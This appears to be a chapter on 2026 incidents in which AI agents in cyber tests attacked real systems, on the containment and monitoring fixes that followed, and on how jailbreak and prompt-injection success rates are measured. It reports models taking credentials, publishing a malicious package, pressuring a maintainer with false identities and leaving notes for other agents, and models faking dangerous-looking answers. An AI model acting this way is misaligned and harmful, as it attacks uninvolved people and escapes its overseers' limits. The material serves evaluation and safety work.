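OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 past runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. All six involved test environments from Irregular, a security firm that builds cyber evaluations for AI companies. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

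None of the runs required sophisticated hacking. Four of them, all with Claude Opus 4.7, attacked the same company, whose web domain had the same name as the fictional target. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's web application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

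The earliest of these runs dated from April, and the review began on 23 July. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could initially reach had noticed anything.

The review also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic (2026) reported later. It occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, which is investigating independently. That brought the total to seven runs.

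Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public addresses. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. This is reassuring, although the first scan would have missed any run that left no recognisable trace of internet access.

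Incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, a group with 1,000 runs would have a 96% chance of seeing no incident and might wrongly conclude that its environment was isolated. The real risk was spread much less evenly across runs, since four of the six used the same task. Still, a clean record over a modest number of runs is poor evidence of isolation. Checking the connection directly is quicker and far more informative.

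OpenAI had a similar case with the same supplier. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026), OpenAI had told GPT-5.6 Sol that it had no internet access, but the environment was online by mistake, and the model exploited a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise. SC Media reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario, so one supplier's error affected several developers. However, Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents, so the fault may have been in the set-up those scenarios shared.

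Anthropic has changed its mind about how far the models were to blame. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends). After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly. The models' conduct made the harm worse, but Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

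### Online on purpose: AISI's ranges

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a comparison between an existing cyber range and a new one, in which seven models made 122 runs. AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it deliberately gave them internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent left public messages and accounts for other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI has found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was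 narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in the same run. At least one unsanctioned action occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%), 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%), and none of the 44 runs of the other five models. These percentages are an unreliable guide to how the models would behave elsewhere, because most of the activity came from one agent's sustained effort and some later runs built on what earlier ones had left behind.

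AISI ran the agents in sandboxed virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack the institute's systems. But AISI had no comparable barrier between the agents and the outside world, and it hadn't told them to stay off real systems or leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope. AISI thinks this encouraged agents to overstep but doesn't fully explain why they did, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

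Visibility was poor too. Staff found the problem on 28 July, three days after the activity began, when general security monitoring flagged traffic leaving through an anonymity network. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that AISI has since scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

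The three failures call for different repairs. The table gives a judgement of what each control would probably have done.

| Control | Breakout (OpenAI) | Online by mistake (Irregular) | Online on purpose (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking before each run that the internet is unreachable | Little, since the route out was an unknown flaw | Would have exposed the fault | Nothing, since access was intended |
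| A stronger sandbox | Might have held | Nothing, since there was no barrier to break | Nothing |
| A short list of permitted addresses | Little, if the flaw is in a permitted service | Would have blocked the real targets | Would have blocked much of the activity |
| A live monitor that can stop a run | Could have limited the damage | Could have limited the damage | Could have limited the damage |
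| Clear instructions about scope | Uncertain | Might have stopped some models | Doubtful for Mythos 5 |

The bottom row is based on experiments. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, the model stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. AISI had a worse result with its own case. It repeatedly edited the summary of earlier events that Mythos 5 worked from, to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the attack rate did not fall. Instructions are worth giving because they cost almost nothing, but they can't replace a barrier.

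### What the evaluators changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had finished a first phase of security work, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most evaluation activity. It had made the three changes it promised in August: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations while they run, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests and their environments.

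This kind of test used to allow internet access by default. Under the policy AISI set out in August, staff must justify that access each time, and finer network controls limit what an agent can contact. The institute already had such controls in all its other evaluations. Monitors should be able to flag or block actions outside the test's scope as they happen. Designers now have to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and to check that the task can be solved in the intended way.

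Live monitoring is the biggest change from earlier practice. Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's technology chief, warned that detection after the fact "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

Anthropic paused external cyber testing of its unreleased models and resumed it under new conditions. The company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Partners who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now, by default, run the tests in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. They must verify this isolation before every evaluation. They must also confirm that each challenge is solvable, state what is in scope, have the model look for a way out of the sandbox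 under close human supervision, and monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the evaluation.

A prompt should include the instruction "You should not access the internet" rather than the claim "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures a machine so that it can reach the internet, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to assume that any real website is part of the test.

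The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* ("SI" stands for super intelligence) summarises ten practices that the three US agencies issued on 16 October. They include giving agents only the access a task needs, routing permitted traffic through a monitored gateway, discarding machines after one use, and planning how to shut agents down if a monitor fails. The agencies also suggest planting decoys that reveal when an agent has strayed outside its bounds. These practices are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. According to TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026), regulators have yet to settle whether these breaches qualify, and by late August no European authority had said publicly that it had received a report.

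### The dispute over internet access

These changes leave open whether a cyber test should ever have internet access. The disagreement turns on three premises.

1. A test shows what an agent could do in a real attack only if its conditions resemble those of a real attack.
2. Real attackers have the internet.
3. An agent with internet access can harm people who never agreed to take part in the test.

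The first two are reasons to connect the environment, and the third is a reason to keep it closed. Each is at least partly true, so the disagreement is about how widely each one applies.

Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, defends the first premise. He told TNW that benchmarking a model's capabilities means getting "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". His firm sells realistic tests and supplied the environments that were online by mistake, so he has a stake in the answer, but his point has some merit. If an agent fails offline because it lacks a tool that any criminal could download, the evaluator will underestimate the danger, and a developer may release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

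The premise matters less for other purposes. Testing both models on the same closed range is usually enough to find out whether a new model is better than the last one. Ranges are simplified anyway, and even Zero Energy had no human defenders.

Internet access makes a test more realistic, but it can also make the score less valid. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing a range unaided, and every agent that succeeds leaves notes online that all later agents find and follow. Over ten runs in sequence, the average success rate would be 41%, about four times the model's unaided rate. This is a practical concern, since AISI's agents have left messages for one another. An agent may also find a published solution online.

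The second premise treats several different uses of the internet as one. AISI opened the connection so that agents could download tools, but an evaluator can instead copy a large library of tools and manuals into the sandbox beforehand. After OpenAI's breakout, a preloaded copy looks safer than a relay that fetches packages on request, because the copy needs no live connection to the outside. Simulated services, such as a mock code-hosting site or a mail server with scripted users, can cover much of the remaining need for internet access.

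Simulation has its own drawbacks. Someone has to build the services and keep them current, and any unusual tool an agent tries to use will be missing. Scripted users are a poor substitute for people, so a test of whether an agent can deceive a software maintainer would need consenting human participants. A convincing imitation of the internet also makes it harder for a model to distinguish the real internet from the simulation if the barrier fails.

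Simulations are even weaker evidence of how a model would behave outside them. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in roughly 30% of attempts, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models always correctly stated beforehand that the environment was simulated, so the results don't show what they would have done on a real network. This limitation is serious for research into models' motives, but less so for tests that only measure whether an agent has the skill to complete an attack.

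After the summer of 2026 the third premise is hard to dispute. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, argued to TNW that models are already being tested on the internet, whether or not anyone intended it, and that there is no going back. That may describe the situation accurately, but past accidents are a poor reason to allow more exposure. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security firm SentinelOne pointed out that some victims may still be unknown. A more realistic test benefits the evaluator, and perhaps the public, but the risk falls on strangers who can't refuse it.

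Some organisations want to keep some internet access but control it. AISI requires a justification. Anthropic will consider access for tests of its unreleased models if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. Both policies depend on live monitoring, which has to be fast as well as accurate. OpenAI aims to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, TNW reports. The malicious package in the Irregular case was public for about an hour, so an alert that met this target could still have come halfway through the exposure. Anthropic's new monitor for its internal tests is better suited because it blocks suspicious actions before they run.

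No monitor will catch everything. If 8% of runs involved an unsanctioned action, as in AISI's test, a monitor that stopped 95% of those would still miss four in every 1,000 runs. Monitors that rely on a model's stated reasoning can also be misled by it. One of Anthropic's new after-the-fact monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classed the environment as simulated based on the model's reasoning, although the live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

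On this evidence, cyber tests should run offline unless the evaluator can name something online that the test needs and that can't be copied or simulated. Few tests will meet this condition, and those that do should be run by organisations that can monitor every run and stop it immediately.

### What this asks of a small university group

Most university groups will never handle an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and Anthropic exempts customers who use its safeguarded models from its new rules. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can do so without the developer's filters. AISI found in July that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap stays that small, any group with enough hardware will soon be able to run a model as capable as those in the July incidents.

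Suppose two researchers want to test how well an AI model attacks a network of five machines. They should run the network in virtual machines on a computer that holds no university passwords or research data and has no route to the campus network. They should download every tool beforehand and then cut the network's internet connection. The last step is easy to overlook because Docker lets containers make outgoing connections by default. If the model runs on someone else's servers, only the machine running Inspect needs to be online, and the access key should stay on that machine.

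Before each batch of runs, one person tries to reach a public website, a campus server and the host computer from inside the sandbox. All three attempts should fail. Another person works through the known solution to confirm that the task is possible, since an agent with no legitimate way forward is more likely to look for an illegitimate one. They save the results of both checks with the exact configuration. SC Media recommends a comparable record for commercial tests, so that a customer who learns of a fault months later can find out which runs it affected. A group that rents a cyber range should ask its supplier for this record.

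Watching the runs is harder. Those in the Irregular incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. At 20 hours each, 50 runs would take 1,000 hours, far more than two people can watch. A closed network makes this manageable because nothing in the sandbox has a legitimate reason to contact the outside world, so a simple rule can end the run and alert a researcher whenever anything tries to. On an open network, the monitor would have to identify the harmful connections among thousands, which would require another capable model and people to respond to its alerts at night.

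The group also needs someone with the authority to shut everything down, and a list of whom to tell if something gets out, starting with the university's security team. None of this requires much equipment, but it takes skilled work that a doctoral student may not have time for. Such a group can't responsibly run deliberate tests of sandbox escape alone, or tests on the open internet with the safeguards off. If it can't manage a closed range either, it can still study prompt injection in an environment like AgentDojo, where the agent has no command line and can only act on dummy data.

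## When attack success rates can be compared

Readers will compare the attack success rate (ASR) that one team measures for email agents in AgentDojo with the rates other teams report. If one team reports 40% and another reports 65%, that alone doesn't mean that the second model is less safe or the second attack stronger. Similarly, a doctor couldn't tell which of two drugs works better by comparing three-year survival on the old one with two-year survival on the new one, even with more patients. Chouldechova and colleagues use this analogy to argue that many published ASR comparisons don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

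### What the rate estimates

An ASR describes runs that testers have made, while the conclusions concern runs that nobody has made yet. The underlying probability that an ASR estimates, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability α, depends on three choices:

- The *success criteria*, s. For a request P and a response R, s(R; P) is 1 if the response really is the behaviour the testers worry about, and 0 otherwise.
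- The *distribution of goals*, D. This states which harmful requests or actions an attacker might want, and how often each comes up.
- The *conditions*, C. These cover what the attacker knows, can change and can spend, along with the target's settings.

If the attacker gets one attempt at each goal, then

α = Pr[s(R; P) = 1],

where P is a random goal from D and R is the target's response to an attack under C. Testers can't observe α directly. They use a list of n test goals in place of D and a judge J in place of s, and report

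ASR = (J(R₁; P₁) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ))/n.

Two ASRs can be compared only if it makes sense to compare their α's, a requirement Chouldechova and colleagues call *conceptual coherence*. Each ASR must also measure its own α accurately, which they call *measurement validity*. A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't fix a failure to meet either requirement.

An attack success rate is meaningful only when the test conditions are stated, because the same model's rate can vary widely between them. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

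Developers often report attack success in different ways. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 document on Opus 4.8 gave injection rates for several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI's April document on GPT-5.5 gave a single score on an internal test of known attacks. The difference between these figures would be meaningless because they measure different things.

### One attempt or the best of many

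Testers may make several attempts at each attack goal, and the same log can give different success rates depending on how they count those attempts. Suppose they try each of three jailbreak templates once on each of four goals. Template A works on goals 1 and 2, B on goal 3 and C on goal 1, and none works on goal 4.

| Rule | Count | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 4 of 12 attempts | 33% |
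| Best single template | A, with 2 of 4 goals | 50% |
| Any template, goal by goal | 3 of 4 goals | 75% |

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists both averages and any-success rules among the definitions of attack success rate in use. Labels don't reliably show which definition a paper uses. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" meant the best single template in one paper and success with any template in another.

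Testers will also overstate the best template's success rate if they select that template using the same goals they report results on. CAISI avoided this in its AgentDojo tests by developing attacks on some user tasks and measuring them on others.

Repetition raises the rate even if the attack never changes. If one attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. At least one succeeds with probability

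1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt has a probability p = 2% of success, the chance that at least one of K = 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If every goal has this p, two honest teams could publish 2% and 64% for the same attack on the same model, because one gave the attack a single attempt per goal and the other gave it 50.

Chouldechova and colleagues found such a mismatch in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues reported ASRs of 0.31 for GCG and 0.89 for Generation Exploitation.

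GCG, however, got one response per request. Generation Exploitation got eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring program picked the most harmful-looking one for the judge. With 392 samples, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. Generation Exploitation's 0.89 against GCG's 0.31 is therefore no evidence that it is the better attack, though it may be. A fairer test would have tried 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced on the way to its final one.

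Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment with 49 samples at every setting. On the 13B model, the one-attempt ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancel in the one-attempt average, but the best-of-49 ASR rises because a small chance per attempt can be enough to produce one success in 49 attempts.

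Two models can have the same one-attempt ASR of 2% on 100 goals but different ASRs after 50 attempts. If every goal has a 2% chance of success per attempt on the first model, its expected ASR with 50 attempts is 64%. In the extreme case where two goals always succeed on the second model and the other 98 never do, its ASR is still 2%. Converting a one-attempt average into a best-of-50 rate therefore requires knowing how the chances vary between goals.

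Resampling alone is also a surprisingly strong attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, giving each roughly 50 tries per request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best jailbreak had a success rate of 0.88 and most scored below 0.6, while sending each request once without a jailbreak scored 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to that model without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and got 0.83.

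That result needs careful interpretation because the two teams used different judges, the method requires control of the temperature setting, and judging 50 erratic responses creates 50 chances for a false positive. Even so, anyone who reports a new jailbreak on a best-of-K basis should show that it beats K plain requests.

The same effects appear in tests of newer models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. As in CAISI's tests, the rates rose less than they would have if every goal had been equally likely to succeed, which would have given 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes rates for fifteen attempts of 20.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% on Claude Opus 5. The two models would look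 similar if the 2.0% were compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's rate for one attempt, which was 3.1%.

Even the ranking of two attacks can depend on K. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One that makes small random changes to the request started behind a more elaborate rival and had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. They model the spread of chances across goals with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large K, the share of goals still unbroken is then roughly

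1 − ASR(K) ≈ c × K^(−a),

where c and a come from the fitted curve. If a is 0.25, ten times as many attempts leave 56% of the surviving goals unbroken. If a is 0.5, they leave only 32%. With 100 attempts per goal, this method predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler estimate. The fitted values belong to one combination of attack, target, judge and goals, so they don't carry over to another.

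### Test requests that aren't harmful

A coherent rate can still measure the wrong thing, because the test goals may represent D poorly. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories that AI companies' usage policies restrict. When they sent the requests without any jailbreak, the models' ASRs ranged from 0.31 to 0.52, and some categories reached 0.8 to 0.94.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that some of this occurs because the policies, sensibly read, don't prohibit answering certain requests. One in the "adult content" category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how subscriptions to adult websites work.

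They then checked the ten "political activities" requests against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. A full answer would clearly have broken the policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. Several requests ask only whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign emails. A model that replies "yes, what is the campaign about?" has produced nothing harmful, but a judge that checks only for refusals will count the reply as a successful attack.

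Including harmless requests in a test of harmful ones can make overcautious models look safer. Suppose a list contains 80 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones, and two models refuse all 80 harmful requests. The first also refuses the 20 harmless ones, while the second answers them. A judge that counts every answer as a successful attack gives the first model a success rate of 0% and the second 20%, although neither answered a harmful request.

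Comparisons between categories are even weaker, because nobody has matched the categories' difficulty. Attacks may succeed on 60% of adult content requests and 20% of hate speech requests because the adult content requests are milder. The comparison would make sense if both sets reflected what users of a deployed system ask for. The higher rate would then show where the system misbehaves more often in use, but not that it has a deeper weakness there.

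An average also gives every goal the same weight. CAISI's five attack goals in AgentDojo ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. An agent that carries out the ransom attack in one of ten attempts may worry its owner more than an agent that sends the harmless email every time. Publishing the rate for each goal lets readers apply their own weights.

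### How the judge's mistakes change the rate

The judge is a stand-in too. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of genuine successes that the judge marks as successes. Let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Genuine successes make up α of the cases and failures make up 1 − α, so with one attempt per goal the expected rate is

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

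Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two equally safe models, both with α = 0.5. The judge is right 80% of the time on each model, but it makes different kinds of errors on the two.

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.46 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.60 |

The measured attack success rates differ by 14 points even though the true rates are the same. This gap appeared despite using the same judge on both models and checking that it was equally accurate on both.

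Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe answer for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an attack success rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge reversed which model appeared more vulnerable.

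In *What Counts as Attack Success*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) attacked two Llama models with GCG and gave the same responses to eight automated judges. One of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 responses by hand. Her labels gave attack success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, which is practically a tie. The HarmBench classifier, one of the judges, gave 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation filter gave 3.5% and 7.7%.

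The classifier had missed 14 of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The filter had flagged 32 of Llama 3's refusals, mostly because the refusals mentioned bombs or weapons. Only the filter's gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and another person might have labelled some responses differently. Large differences between attacks were more reliable. A second attack, which edits the model itself to suppress refusals, scored 58 to 91 points higher than GCG under all eight judges.

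Some disagreements between judges come from different success criteria rather than mistakes. One judge may check whether the model did what was requested, and another whether the answer could hurt anyone. An absurd fake news story about pirates, written on request, meets the first criterion but not the second. Nobody can tell whether a judge is accurate without a definition of harm, but Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave none and only five developed their own.

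The scoring threshold can also change the attack success rate (ASR) substantially. In one study, one judge graded responses from 1 to 5. Counting grades of 3 and above as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

Style also affects judges' verdicts. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge*, took responses that judges had correctly flagged and added a refusal sentence before the unchanged harmful text. Three small general-purpose models used as judges then changed their verdict in 39% to 88% of cases. The HarmBench classifier almost never changed its verdict, although an attack that exploited access to its weights reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. Some judges will therefore rate a target model that apologises before it complies as safer than one that complies directly.

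More capable models create the opposite problem. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) describes models that meet harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but don't work. One answer listed chemicals that don't exist. When the researchers asked more than 80 models to write such fakes, the output fooled every judge they tried, and better models wrote better fakes. Because the researchers told the models to fake, this doesn't show how often models do so in ordinary jailbreak tests. Where they do, a judge's false positive rate will rise with the target's ability, and comparisons will make strong models look more vulnerable relative to weak ones than they are.

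### False alarms add up

Best-of-K counting greatly increases the effect of a judge's false alarms on ASR. Consider a model that never gives a harmful answer, and a judge that wrongly flags 2% of its responses. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, so the model gets an ASR of about 64%. A perfect judge would give the same ASR to a model that answers harmfully 2% of the time.

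Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found this pattern in real attacks. They collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. In one comparison, an attack that samples until the judge flags a response had the highest reported attack success rate, but the lowest once they discounted false positives. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first.

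The researchers found that judges do little better than chance, but they labelled only responses that a judge had flagged. This left out the many plain refusals that judges classify easily, so accuracy across a whole test would be higher. The finding does apply to the cases that decide a best-of-K score, since one flagged response is enough to count as a success.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Schwinn and colleagues found several kinds of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong.

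### Correcting for the judge

Testers who know a judge's error rates can solve the formula for α:

α = (ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists have corrected for the errors of imperfect medical tests since 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt their method to model judges and add a confidence interval. Suppose a judge labels 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes, and reports an attack success rate of 50%. The corrected rate is (0.5 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 33%. If the judge's error rates were estimated from 100 human-labelled successes and 100 human-labelled failures, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 43%, even if the judge has scored a very large number of responses. Most published attack success rates have no such interval, so they look more precise than they are.

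The correction works only if the judge's error rates are accurate for each model. For the two equally safe models in the example, using each model's own rates gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.6 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.6, which are both 0.5. If the testers instead use the pooled averages, a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23, they get 0.38 and 0.62, and the false gap grows from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) allows one set of error rates to be used for several models only if the judge errs equally on all of them.

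The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor. If TPR − FPR is only 0.1, a one-point error in the ASR becomes a ten-point error in α.

As a shortcut, Gao and Schwinn and colleagues multiply the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't account for successes the judge missed. Human labellers found about 45% of Gao's 596 responses harmful. The HarmBench classifier flags 53% of the 596, and the shortcut lowers that to 44%, close to the human figure. One general-purpose judge flags only 8%, and the shortcut leaves that at 8%.

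Precision also depends on how common real successes are. If only 5% of responses were harmful and the classifier kept the same TPR and FPR, it would flag about 20% of responses. Multiplying that 20% by the old precision would give 17%, more than three times the true rate. The full formula needs more labels but avoids both problems.

Agent tests can avoid much of this problem if code checks the outcome, as in AgentDojo. *GreyZone* (2026) describes an attack on a coding agent in which the attacking software used each reply to improve its request, but the secret credential never appeared in anything the attacker could read. A judge might still have counted the attack as a success because the agent's tone was cooperative. Outcome checks work for theft and unauthorised payments, but they can't determine whether an essay counts as propaganda.

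### If one success is enough

Many people who attack AI systems for a living would say that success rates don't matter for their work, which is to find a way in, show it to the developer and get it fixed. One reproducible success is enough for that. Chouldechova and colleagues agree, and criticize only people who produce rates and compare them. Showing that an attack is possible doesn't require a distribution of goals or a rule for counting attempts, but it does require success criteria and someone to check the output. Otherwise, a recipe that lists nonexistent chemicals could be counted as a success.

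Showing that a model can be broken isn't enough to rank it against others. In the competition that CAISI analysed, attackers broke all 13 models at least once, so knowing that a model was broken doesn't help a buyer choose between them. Anyone who says that one model is safer than another, or that a defence helped, is making a claim about attack success rates, even if they don't publish any.

Whether a failure outweighs a clean result depends on how rare the harm is, as Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of requests, and a tester sends 520. Getting no harmful answers is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is good evidence for that rate. Getting exactly one also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because the tester would expect about five at the higher rate.

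If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, getting no harmful answers favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, and getting one favours the higher rate by 1.5 to 1, so neither result would be strong evidence. These calculations assume independent requests from a fixed distribution, an assumption that fits a benchmark better than a persistent human attacker.

Kaur's work also bears on which attack to use for a comparison. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe models doesn't show which are safer. Allowing a very large number of attempts, K, has the same effect, because it pushes the success rate for every model with any weakness towards 100%. K is most useful for ranking models when their rates still differ, and for estimating danger when it matches the number of attempts a real attacker could make. These values may be very different, which is a good reason to publish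 the rate at several values of K.

### What a shared platform has to fix

A platform that runs everyone's tests with the same code removes some accidental differences, but the two equally safe models would still have scored 0.46 and 0.60 on it. To make rates comparable, the platform must control, or at least record, each part of the definition of α.

| Part | What the platform should fix | What it should publish |
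|---|---|---|
| Success criteria | A written rule, with examples of borderline cases | The rule itself, beside every rate |
| Goals | A versioned list that people have checked for harmless requests | A rate for each goal as well as the average |
| Conditions | The target's settings and safeguards, and the attacker's access | Any departure from them |
| Counting | The number of attempts and the rule for combining them | Rates at several values of K |
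| Judge | Its version, instructions and scoring threshold | Its TPR and FPR for each target and each type of attack |

The platform should also run a baseline of plain requests, as MLCommons does. For best-of-K rates, each plain request also needs K attempts. Otherwise, the attack's measured effect will include the effect of resampling.

The most useful record to keep is the result of every attempt, labelled by goal, attack, setting and sample. Readers can then turn a best-of-50 rate into a one-attempt rate, drop a faulty request or apply a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments partly because existing logs weren't detailed enough for this. Storing text costs little compared with running the models again.

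Human labels are the expensive part. With five models and four attacks, labelling 200 responses for each of the 20 combinations would require 4,000 labels. Starting with the responses on which judges disagree would save work. In the test by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and the remaining 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes. Judges can also all be wrong about the same response, so the platform would still need human labels for a random sample of the responses on which they agree.

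Attack success rates can be comparable even if the tests differ in some ways. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where a fair test needs one definition but different prompts in English and French. Similarly, a bank's agent and a hospital's can face different injected text, as long as the success criteria, the attacker's resources and the counting rule match, and the goals are comparable in kind and difficulty. Only people who know both systems can judge whether the goals are comparable, and a platform can only give them a place to record their reasons.

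## Repeating a security result

Suppose a team attacks its email agent, measures an attack success rate of 40%, and publishes the result with the attack goals, counting rule and judge it used. A year later, another team runs the same test and gets 25%. The first team may have made a mistake, the second may have set something up differently, or the model may have changed. Anyone relying on the 40% figure needs to know which explanation is right, but often there is no way to find out.

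### Three ways to repeat a result

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines three terms:

- *Repeatability* (same team, same setup). Researchers can reliably get their own result again.
- *Reproducibility* (another team, same setup). An independent group gets the result using the original team's code and data.
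- *Replicability* (another team, another setup). An independent group gets the result using code and data it has developed itself.

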